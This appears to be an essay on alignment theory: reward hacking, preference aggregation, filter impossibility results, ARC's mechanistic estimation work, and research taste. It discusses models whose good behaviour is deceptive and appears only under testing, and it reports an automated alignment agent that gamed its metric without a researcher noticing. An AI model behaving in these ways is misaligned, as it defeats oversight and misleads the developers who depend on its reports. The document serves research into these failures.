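It is less clear whether anyone has changed a training reward because of this work. Some published recipes give models an incentive to guess. Under DAPO's reward, for example, an honest "I don't know" earns the same score as a wrong answer. A developer could give abstentions a reward of 0 and errors −3, but none of the fifteen training choices taken from published recipes does anything like this. In November 2026, Vempala still described the reward for guessing as "industry-wide".

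### Reward functions that nobody can game

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) asked when a proxy reward is completely safe to optimize. They call two reward functions hackable if the functions rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. If no such pair exists, a policy change that raises the proxy reward can never lower the true reward.

One of their examples is a cleaning robot. The true reward is 1 point for each of three rooms it cleans, but the proxy counts only the attic and the bedroom. If the robot has a fixed list of rooms to clean, this proxy is unhackable, because skipping the kitchen loses at most 1 point of true reward and any gain in the proxy adds at least 1 back. The proxy becomes hackable if the robot can act randomly. A robot that cleans only the attic, and only half the time, earns 0.5 under both rewards. One that always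 cleans only the kitchen earns 0 under the proxy and 1 under the true reward, so it scores lower under the proxy even though it is the better robot.

Skalse and colleagues prove that almost any two reward functions are hackable, meaning that some change of policy raises expected reward under one and lowers it under the other. Over all stochastic policies, the only exceptions are pairs that rank every policy identically and pairs in which one function gives every policy the same value. The argument is simplest for policies that can pick a plan at random at the start and stick to it.

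1. If two nonconstant reward functions are unhackable, some policy is best under both, and another is worst under both.
2. Mixing these two policies in different proportions gives every value in between. So for any other policy, there is one mixture that the first reward function values equally and one that the second values equally.
3. If these two mixtures differ, a mixture halfway between them is better than the policy under one reward function and worse under the other. This would make the pair hackable, so the mixtures must be the same, and the two functions must rank all policies identically.

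The theorem still applies when the policies are limited to those with nearly the highest proxy reward, or to those within any KL budget around a base model that gives every action some probability. A KL penalty can't make a proxy unhackable, though it can limit the damage from a bad one.

The theorem was little help to developers choosing a reward model. Under its definition, a proxy that misranks two almost equally good policies is hackable, just like one that rewards the opposite of what the developer wants. Developers couldn't use the theorem to estimate how much true reward they might lose, or whether training would find the bad policy. Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict" and stress that a hackable reward need not lead to hacking. They recommend limiting the possible policies or the amount of optimization. Developers were already doing this with KL penalties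 and early stopping after seeing over-optimization in experiments.

The paper influenced how researchers talk about the problem. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), a survey of unintended AI behavior, cites it when defining reward hacking. But developers in the survey use practical remedies, either revising the reward or fixing the environment that the agent exploited.

Restricting the set of policies makes the idea more useful. For any finite set of policies that differ in behavior, Skalse and colleagues prove that every reward function has a nontrivial unhackable partner. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) considers only two policies, a reference policy and the best policy under a repaired proxy. Under the paper's assumptions, the two rewards are not hackable on that pair. This guarantee is much weaker, but it matches a developer's usual decision about whether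 to replace the old model with the new one.

A developer can also check a small set of checkpoints directly. Ten checkpoints from a training run form 45 pairs. If the reward model ranks every pair the same way as a trusted judge, the reward is unhackable on that set, provided the judge is right. The check covers only those ten checkpoints, so the developer has to repeat it if training continues.

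### Combining conflicting preferences

Annotators disagree, so even a reward model that fits its data well may have no single true reward to approximate. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that with three or more options, no rule can turn every possible set of individual rankings into one collective ranking while meeting three conditions. If everyone prefers one option to another, the collective ranking must place the preferred option higher. The collective order of two options must depend only on how people rank those two, and no single person's ranking may always prevail.

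Ordinary reward modeling breaks the second condition. Suppose three of five annotators rank three responses A, B, C, and the other two rank them B, C, A. Most prefer A to B, but if each annotator compares all three pairs, B wins seven comparisons, A wins six and C wins two. A Bradley–Terry reward model fitted to these comparisons gives B the highest score and predicts that people prefer B to A 58% of the time, when the real figure is 40%. Without C in the dataset, the model would score A higher than B. A developer can thus reverse the order of two responses by adding a third that no annotator ranks first.

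*On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* (Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay, 2026) describes two recent results. Qiu (2025) proves Arrow-style impossibility results for systems that learn from a finite sample of preferences. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) show that a linear reward model trained on comparisons can score a response higher than another that is better on every criterion, which violates the spirit of Arrow's first condition.

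One alternative, which Rémi Munos and colleagues proposed in 2023, is Nash learning from human feedback, which gives up the collective ranking. A model predicts which of two responses people would prefer, without scoring either. Training then looks for a policy whose responses people prefer at least half the time over those of any other policy. Such a policy always exists if it can choose responses at random. If three equal groups rank three responses ABC, BCA and CAB, each response beats one rival and loses to the other by two to one. The solution is then to give each response a third of the time.

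In the example with five annotators, Nash learning would always choose A, because A beats both rivals by three to two. This isn't obviously better than choosing B, since two annotators rank A last and nobody ranks B last. The developer has to decide whether to follow the majority or look for a compromise, and Arrow's theorem doesn't settle that.

None of the fifteen choices taken from published recipes involves Nash learning, although six recipes are too few to show how widely developers use it. Developers also need it less when a program checks the answers, because annotators' preferences then don't affect the reward. With written criteria, like those DeepSeek uses for tasks without a simple checker, the people who write the criteria settle the disagreements in advance. This makes training simpler but gives those people more influence.

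### Results that depend on unproved hypotheses

Some impossibility theorems depend on unproved hypotheses. Dutt and colleagues describe a result by Ball and colleagues (2025) about safety filters, which are programs that screen a model's prompts or responses. The result relies on pseudorandom functions, which are easy to compute with a secret key but look random to any fast program without it. If these functions exist, then in some cases no fast filter can distinguish harmful from harmless behavior, even though a more powerful model with the key can. Most cryptographers believe they exist, but a proof would also show that P differs from NP. Debate's theoretical advantage over an unaided judge also depends on an unproved hypothesis, that PSPACE is larger than P.

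If such a hypothesis were false, the theorem would lose its support, but that wouldn't by itself give developers a good filter. Even if the hypothesis is true, the filtering result is about the worst case, so a developer can still build a fast filter that catches most of the harmful requests people actually send.

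## How to choose theoretical problems whose answers get used

Most of the theorems that developers left unused in these cases were correct. They had little effect because of the quantities the theorists chose to bound and the assumptions they made to complete the proofs. Researchers call the ability to make such choices well "research taste". *TastyBench*, a project to measure it in language models, divides it into strategic taste (picking the right problem) and tactical taste (picking a good way to attack it). Several groups of theorists have published views on strategic taste, and they disagree about what a useful result looks like.

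### Predicting what usually happens

Simon and colleagues want deep learning theory to resemble physics. They prefer accurate predictions of typical behavior to rigorous worst-case bounds, and want an experiment to confirm every major development. They call such a theory learning mechanics and set seven requirements for it.

- Fundamental: it starts from a basic description of training, and eventually explains any assumptions it makes along the way.
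- Mathematical: it makes unambiguous statements about quantities.
- Predictive: simple, repeatable measurements support its claims.
- Comprehensive: it covers the training process, the internal representations and the final weights in one picture, leaving out detail that doesn't help.
- Intuitive: it favors simple insight over technical complexity.
- Useful: it reduces hyperparameter tuning, helps people design datasets and gives safety work a firmer basis.
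- Humble: it states where it stops applying.

The textbook generalization bound is mathematical, but its value of 197 can't be used to predict anything about a reward model. muP did much better on prediction and usefulness, even though the original explanation for it turned out to be mostly wrong. Theorists who insist on prediction find out early whether an idea works, and experiments on neural networks are unusually easy to run. Simon and colleagues point out that researchers can record every weight, gradient and loss value during training. They think the obstacle to a theory is the complexity of the training process, since none of it is hidden.

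Their approach fits alignment less well because they mainly want to describe coarse averages, while some of the failures that worry alignment researchers are rare. A theory could predict a model's average loss to three decimal places and still miss that the model does something disastrous in one conversation in a million.

### Starting from failures or from definitions

In 2021, Paul Christiano, who co-invented AI safety via debate, described a way to look for the worst case before building anything. A researcher proposes a training method, then tries to think of a plausible story in which it produces a badly misaligned model. If the researcher finds one, they change or drop the method and search again. This takes no compute, and it can expose problems that current models are too weak to show.

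But the method rejects any approach with one plausible failure, even if it usually works well. Developers use KL penalties, best-of-N and PPO with a learned reward model, but all three would be rejected because a policy can exploit errors in the reward. The method is better suited to finding an approach that might work for much more capable systems than to improving a training run this year.

RESI, the Institute for Responsible Superintelligence, wants precise definitions of safety and mechanisms that provably meet them. The cryptographers Shafi Goldwasser and Vinod Vaikuntanathan founded it with Adam Kalai, who worked on the lower bounds for hallucination and left OpenAI for the institute. They argue that testing can find failures but can't show that an important class of failures is absent.

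Their model is the history of encryption, in which designers repeatedly patched schemes and attackers broke them again until researchers defined security exactly. In one standard definition, an attacker chooses two messages, receives an encryption of one of them and has to guess which one was encrypted. The scheme is secure if no fast attacker can do noticeably better than a coin toss. The definition doesn't list specific attacks, so it also covers those nobody has invented yet.

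It isn't clear that a definition like this is possible in AI safety. A cryptographer designs the encryption algorithm and knows what each step does, whereas a developer trains a network without choosing its internal workings. A precise definition can also be of little use, as with the unhackable rewards of Skalse and colleagues, since almost none exist. RESI expects some early definitions to fail, and says an impossibility result may show that researchers need to restate the problem. It plans to test promising designs in real systems and to stay in contact with leading laboratories through visitors. The institute is too new to judge by results. According to its website, it will choose its working groups' topics soon.

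Assumptions also need checking, even when a definition is good. Aaron Roth, a computer scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, includes audits of assumptions in a 2026 course. A theorist could similarly list, before starting a proof, every quantity a developer would need to know to use the result. For the bound on preference training by Li, Yi and colleagues, the list would have included the size of the true reward's weights, which nobody can measure.

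### A test against sampling

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that Christiano founded, also wants to prevent rare failures, but it measures its progress against a method that anyone can run. Neyman, Lecomte and colleagues (2025), in *Competing with sampling*, imagine a developer with a program that labels each of a model's outputs as catastrophic or not. The developer wants to measure how often the model causes a catastrophe and train it to do so less. The usual method is sampling, which means running the model on random inputs and counting the catastrophes. If one input in a billion leads to a catastrophe, a million runs will probably contain none, so training has no examples of the failure to correct.

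Knowing how the model works could make it easier to estimate the probability of a rare catastrophe. In one example, a program reports a catastrophe only when three conditions all hold. Each holds for one input in a million, and an analysis of the model shows they are independent, so the probability of a catastrophe is 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating this directly by sampling would take about 10¹⁸ runs, but estimating the probability of each condition separately takes only about three million in total.

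ARC's matching sampling principle is the conjecture that, for any type of network, some estimator can use the weights and a suitable explanation of the network to estimate its average output while meeting three requirements.

1. For a tolerance of ε, it takes at most a constant multiple of the time needed to run the network on 1/ε² inputs.
2. Its average squared error is at most ε² times the variance of the network's output, which is what sampling achieves with that many inputs.
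3. It is mechanistic, meaning that it works out the answer from the network's structure and never assumes that untested inputs behave like tested ones.

The third requirement has no formal definition, but Neyman and colleagues give an example. Suppose a network outputs 1 on all 100 tested inputs, and the explanation gives no reason to expect an average above zero. Sampling would put the average at 1. A mechanistic estimator counts only the tested outputs and treats the rest as averaging zero, so if the inputs are 100 bits long, it returns 100/2¹⁰⁰, or about 8 × 10⁻²⁹. That estimate is far too low if the network really does always output 1. But a model that behaves well only when tested would fool anyone who relied on sampling, and a mechanistic estimator would not assume that its good behavior extends to untested inputs.

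The explanation may be about as long as the list of weights, and people don't need to understand it. In a first version of the principle, the explanation could have contained the answer. ARC ruled this out by requiring the estimator to answer randomly chosen questions about the network. In another version, finding the explanation must take no more than a constant multiple of the training time. Neyman and colleagues would consider doubling the cost a small sacrifice for avoiding catastrophe.

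They aim only to match sampling because some networks have too little structure to exploit. If the average depends on 1,024 effectively random outcomes and there is time to check only 512, no method does much better than checking 512 of them. They expect much larger gains on trained networks, which have a lot of structure, but this is a hope and doesn't follow from the principle.

### The result for random networks

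In May 2026, ARC published an algorithm that passes the test for one class of networks. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) studies multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), simple networks where every unit in one layer feeds every unit in the next, with random weights and normally distributed inputs.

The algorithm tracks the distribution of values through the network instead of individual inputs. Suppose the value entering a unit is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, and the unit passes on positive values and replaces negative ones with zero. Its average output is then σ/√(2π), or about 0.40σ. Multiplying the units' average outputs by the next layer's weights gives the average inputs to that layer.

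Inside a real network, the values aren't exactly normal and the units are slightly correlated. The algorithm therefore tracks cumulants up to some order K. First-order cumulants are averages, second-order ones are variances and covariances, and higher-order ones measure departures from a normal distribution. For a fixed number of layers, the squared error shrinks as 1/nᴷ, where n is the network's width.

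To reach a squared error of ε², sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε². Wu and colleagues prove that their best algorithm takes time proportional to n/ε² when ε is small enough, so it is faster by a factor of n, up to a constant. The proof assumes polynomial activation functions, and the constant depends on the number of layers in a way they found hard to analyze.

They therefore measured the advantage on networks of width 256 with the more common ReLU activation from the example above. To get a reliable reference value, they ran each network on about 17 billion random inputs. With two hidden layers, the algorithm beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 for the same number of arithmetic operations. With four layers, the factor was between 10 and 100. With eight, the algorithm did worse than sampling when it tracked cumulants up to order 4. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the relative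 error is at most a constant times (L/n)ᴷ, where L is the number of hidden layers. For K = 4, doubling the number of layers would multiply this bound by 16.

*Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, ARC's summary of the work, reports that the advantage is in the number of arithmetic operations, but that the current code often takes longer to run than sampling.

The results on rare events are more relevant to alignment. Wu and colleagues changed the last layer so that its average output became the probability of exceeding a high threshold. They gave the algorithm about as much compute as running the network on 5,695 inputs. Sampling that many inputs gives little information about probabilities below about 1 in 5,700, but the algorithm's error was still under 30% for probabilities 100 times smaller.

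Theory also improved the algorithm. An analysis of the errors showed that cumulants in which the same unit appears more than once are much larger than the others, which led to two corrections. When Wu and colleagues removed the corrections, the error no longer shrank as the network became wider. Researchers used the rate at which an error bound shrinks to choose which version of the method to build, and the experiment confirmed their choice.

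### The distance to trained language models

*Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* compares its result to the base case of a proof by induction, because all training starts from random weights. The missing inductive step is to update the explanation each time training changes the weights. The current method tracks the departures from a normal distribution that matter most in a random network, but training can make quite different departures important.

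Wu and colleagues used their estimates to train an MLP of width 8 to imitate a random MLP of width 16. They followed the gradient of the estimated loss, without sampling any inputs. This worked, but it was slightly less efficient than ordinary training, possibly because the guarantees hold only for random weights.

In *AlgZoo*, ARC released a set of trained networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters. One family finds the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. For two numbers, this means finding the smaller one, and ARC fully understands the 10-parameter network that does it. Its weights imply that it answers correctly except when the two numbers are almost equal. In those cases it compares them after multiplying each by a coefficient, and the two coefficients differ by about 1 part in 2,048. The error rate should therefore be about 1/(2π × 2,048), or 1 in 13,000, which agrees with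 measurements. Estimating the error rate this accurately by sampling would have taken tens of thousands of runs.

ARC roughly matched sampling on a network with 32 parameters. It hasn't yet done so on a network with 432 parameters, which finds the second-largest of ten numbers with 95.3% accuracy. ARC says that matching sampling there would be a major breakthrough. A reward model with 7 billion parameters is about 16 million times larger than the 432-parameter network.

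Size is only one difficulty. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (Winer, 2026) lists what ARC would need to train a model this way: estimators for many kinds of network, tools that detect structure as training adds it, a way to handle real inputs (such as the questions people ask ChatGPT), and a mathematical definition of good behavior. Work on random MLPs with normally distributed inputs doesn't require the last two.

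*Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (Matolcsi, 2025) gives a former ARC employee's reasons for doubting the agenda. Some facts, such as that "Obama" often follows "Barack", have no deeper explanation, so an estimator has to take them as given. But if it can also take as given that the model behaves well when asked, it will miss a model whose good behavior is deceptive. Matolcsi saw no clear way to separate the two kinds of fact, or to decide how much of an explanation to devote to each.

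ARC replied in 2026 that it had changed its position. It now accepts only facts about the outside data as given, prefers the simplest ones, and aims to explain everything that the network computes from them. For example, ARC should be able to estimate from a chess program's weights how much less often the program wins after losing its queen, and do so more accurately than by playing a set of games. The new position is more ambitious but also easier to refute, because if ARC can't produce such an estimate, it can no longer say that the value of a queen is just a fact about the world.

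### The dispute over theory and experiments

Many alignment researchers doubt that theory deserves much effort. Ajeya Cotra, who has written about the risks of advanced AI, thinks most of the remaining work is empirical. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, distinguishes between how well an alignment scheme would work in its ideal form and how well it works in the form developers can carry out. If a scheme falls short mainly because developers can't carry out the ideal form, a better theorem about that form won't help much.

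Kenton and colleagues got debate training to work only by limiting the length of critiques, which no theorem had suggested. But theorists can also work on this gap between theory and practice, as Brown-Cohen and colleagues did when they dropped the assumption that honest debaters have unlimited computing power.

Vaintrob criticizes much theoretical work in *Is theory good or bad for AI safety?*, but he thinks a good understanding of AI will require more theory. He considers some projects at best an excuse for scientists to fund their existing interests. Even good theorists, he says, fall into "elegance traps", where they keep extending a successful idea long after it has stopped producing anything new. He is equally critical of people who dismiss whatever they don't understand, including small ideas that would obviously improve known techniques.

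Vaintrob also points out that an idea's influence is hard to trace, and asks which parts of a cellphone would not exist without the theory of relativity. Counting the theorems cited in training recipes has the same problem.

The most direct reply to Cotra and Shlegeris is that some theory isn't meant to change training now. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano (2026) gives this kind of reason for his return as executive director. He estimates a 20–30% chance that existing alignment and control methods will break down before AI is broadly superhuman. Developers might then have months or a few years to find another approach in the middle of a crisis, so he wants some of the thinking done in advance. On this view, the fact that developers don't use ARC's work today is not a reason to criticize it.

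Christiano doesn't expect the plan to work. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals in time, and estimates that its work over the next few years might reduce the risk of an AI takeover from, say, 20% to 19.6%. He gives less than even odds to finding explanations automatically, the riskier of ARC's two main bets. These figures are his personal judgments. He also writes that the large majority of alignment work should go into scientific understanding and only a little into fundamentally new methods, which puts him closer to Cotra than the dispute might suggest.

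Researchers can excuse any amount of unused theory as preparation for the future, including the elegance traps that Vaintrob describes. ARC defends its approach by pointing to a test it can fail, which checks whether a new algorithm matches sampling on the 432-parameter network. Christiano thinks that if the approach is going to fail, there is a good chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months. Because no developer will try out a theory meant for future systems in the meantime, it needs such a test more than a theory meant for current systems does.

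### Cheap proofs and research judgment

AI has made proofs much easier to produce. In 2026, AI systems proved theorems that mathematicians had been unable to prove for decades, often in a form that a computer could check. RESI plans to use AI agents to test definitions and to write and check proofs, and ARC is hiring someone to automate its work. Faster proofs would help theorists keep up with changing training methods. But they would also make it easy to produce many new bounds with constants that nobody can measure, so choosing what to prove matters more than before.

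AI systems have not shown that they can make this choice well. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether models can tell which of two AI safety research proposals is better. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and experienced researchers scored them, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Researchers' initial scores agreed only 53% of the time. Agreement rose to 68% after discussion, counting only judgments the researchers felt strongly about. Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points out of five, and they estimate that researchers agree on these 77% of the time.

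The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the researchers' favorite in 60% of the pairs. With so few pairs, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points, so even this result is barely distinguishable from chance. Two other leading models, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, scored close to 50%. When Sarah Wang repeated the test in November 2026, two newer models scored near chance and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it.

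Fable 5 did better on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, getting 69% right, which implies that it got only about 4 of the other 18 right. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that, when two proposals answer the same question, models give too much weight to how closely each one answers it. A researcher with good taste may prefer a proposal that changes the question.

*TASTE* covers proposals for experiments, and theory may be harder or easier to judge. It also measures agreement with researchers, not whether a proposal led to anything useful. The researchers' low agreement before discussion suggests that their judgment isn't very reliable either. A stronger test would have models predict which old proposals people later built on, although the models might remember the answers from training.

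AI does much better when an experiment can measure success. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner asked agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 to fix ten problems, including deception, sycophancy and reward hacking, in open models with roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters. Five agents worked on each problem for up to 48 hours. They proposed training methods, trained the model for about 30 minutes at a time and received a score from three to five benchmarks. The score was a geometric mean, so a method that fixed the problem completely on two benchmarks but changed nothing on a third scored zero.

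For all ten problems, the top-scoring method also improved the model on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. The methods chosen for further tests still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Twenty-eight researchers supplied 30 ideas covering seven of the problems, and the best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap to a perfect score and the researchers closed 20%, according to Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*. The comparison favored the AI, because the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while the AI figure is the best of about 150 attempts. Starting the agents from a researcher's idea made no difference to their results.

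The agents didn't need strategic taste because people had already chosen the problems and benchmarks. Bad choices here can spoil the result. When Chen and colleagues let agents optimize a single benchmark, the improvement didn't carry over to other benchmarks. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes a run in which an agent spent some of its time gaming its metric, and a researcher who knew the task well didn't notice. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) warns that automated research could convince developers that a dangerous model is safe, even if no agent is trying to deceive anyone.

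ARC is now trying to turn a theoretical problem into one whose solutions can be scored. With the competition platform AIcrowd, it has set up a public contest to improve on its algorithms for random MLPs, with at least $100,000 in prizes. Entrants submit code that takes a network's weights and estimates its average outputs, and they may use AI to write it. A good score doesn't show whether an entry contains a new idea or a trick that happens to work on random networks. ARC hopes to learn something from the best entries that it can apply to trained networks.
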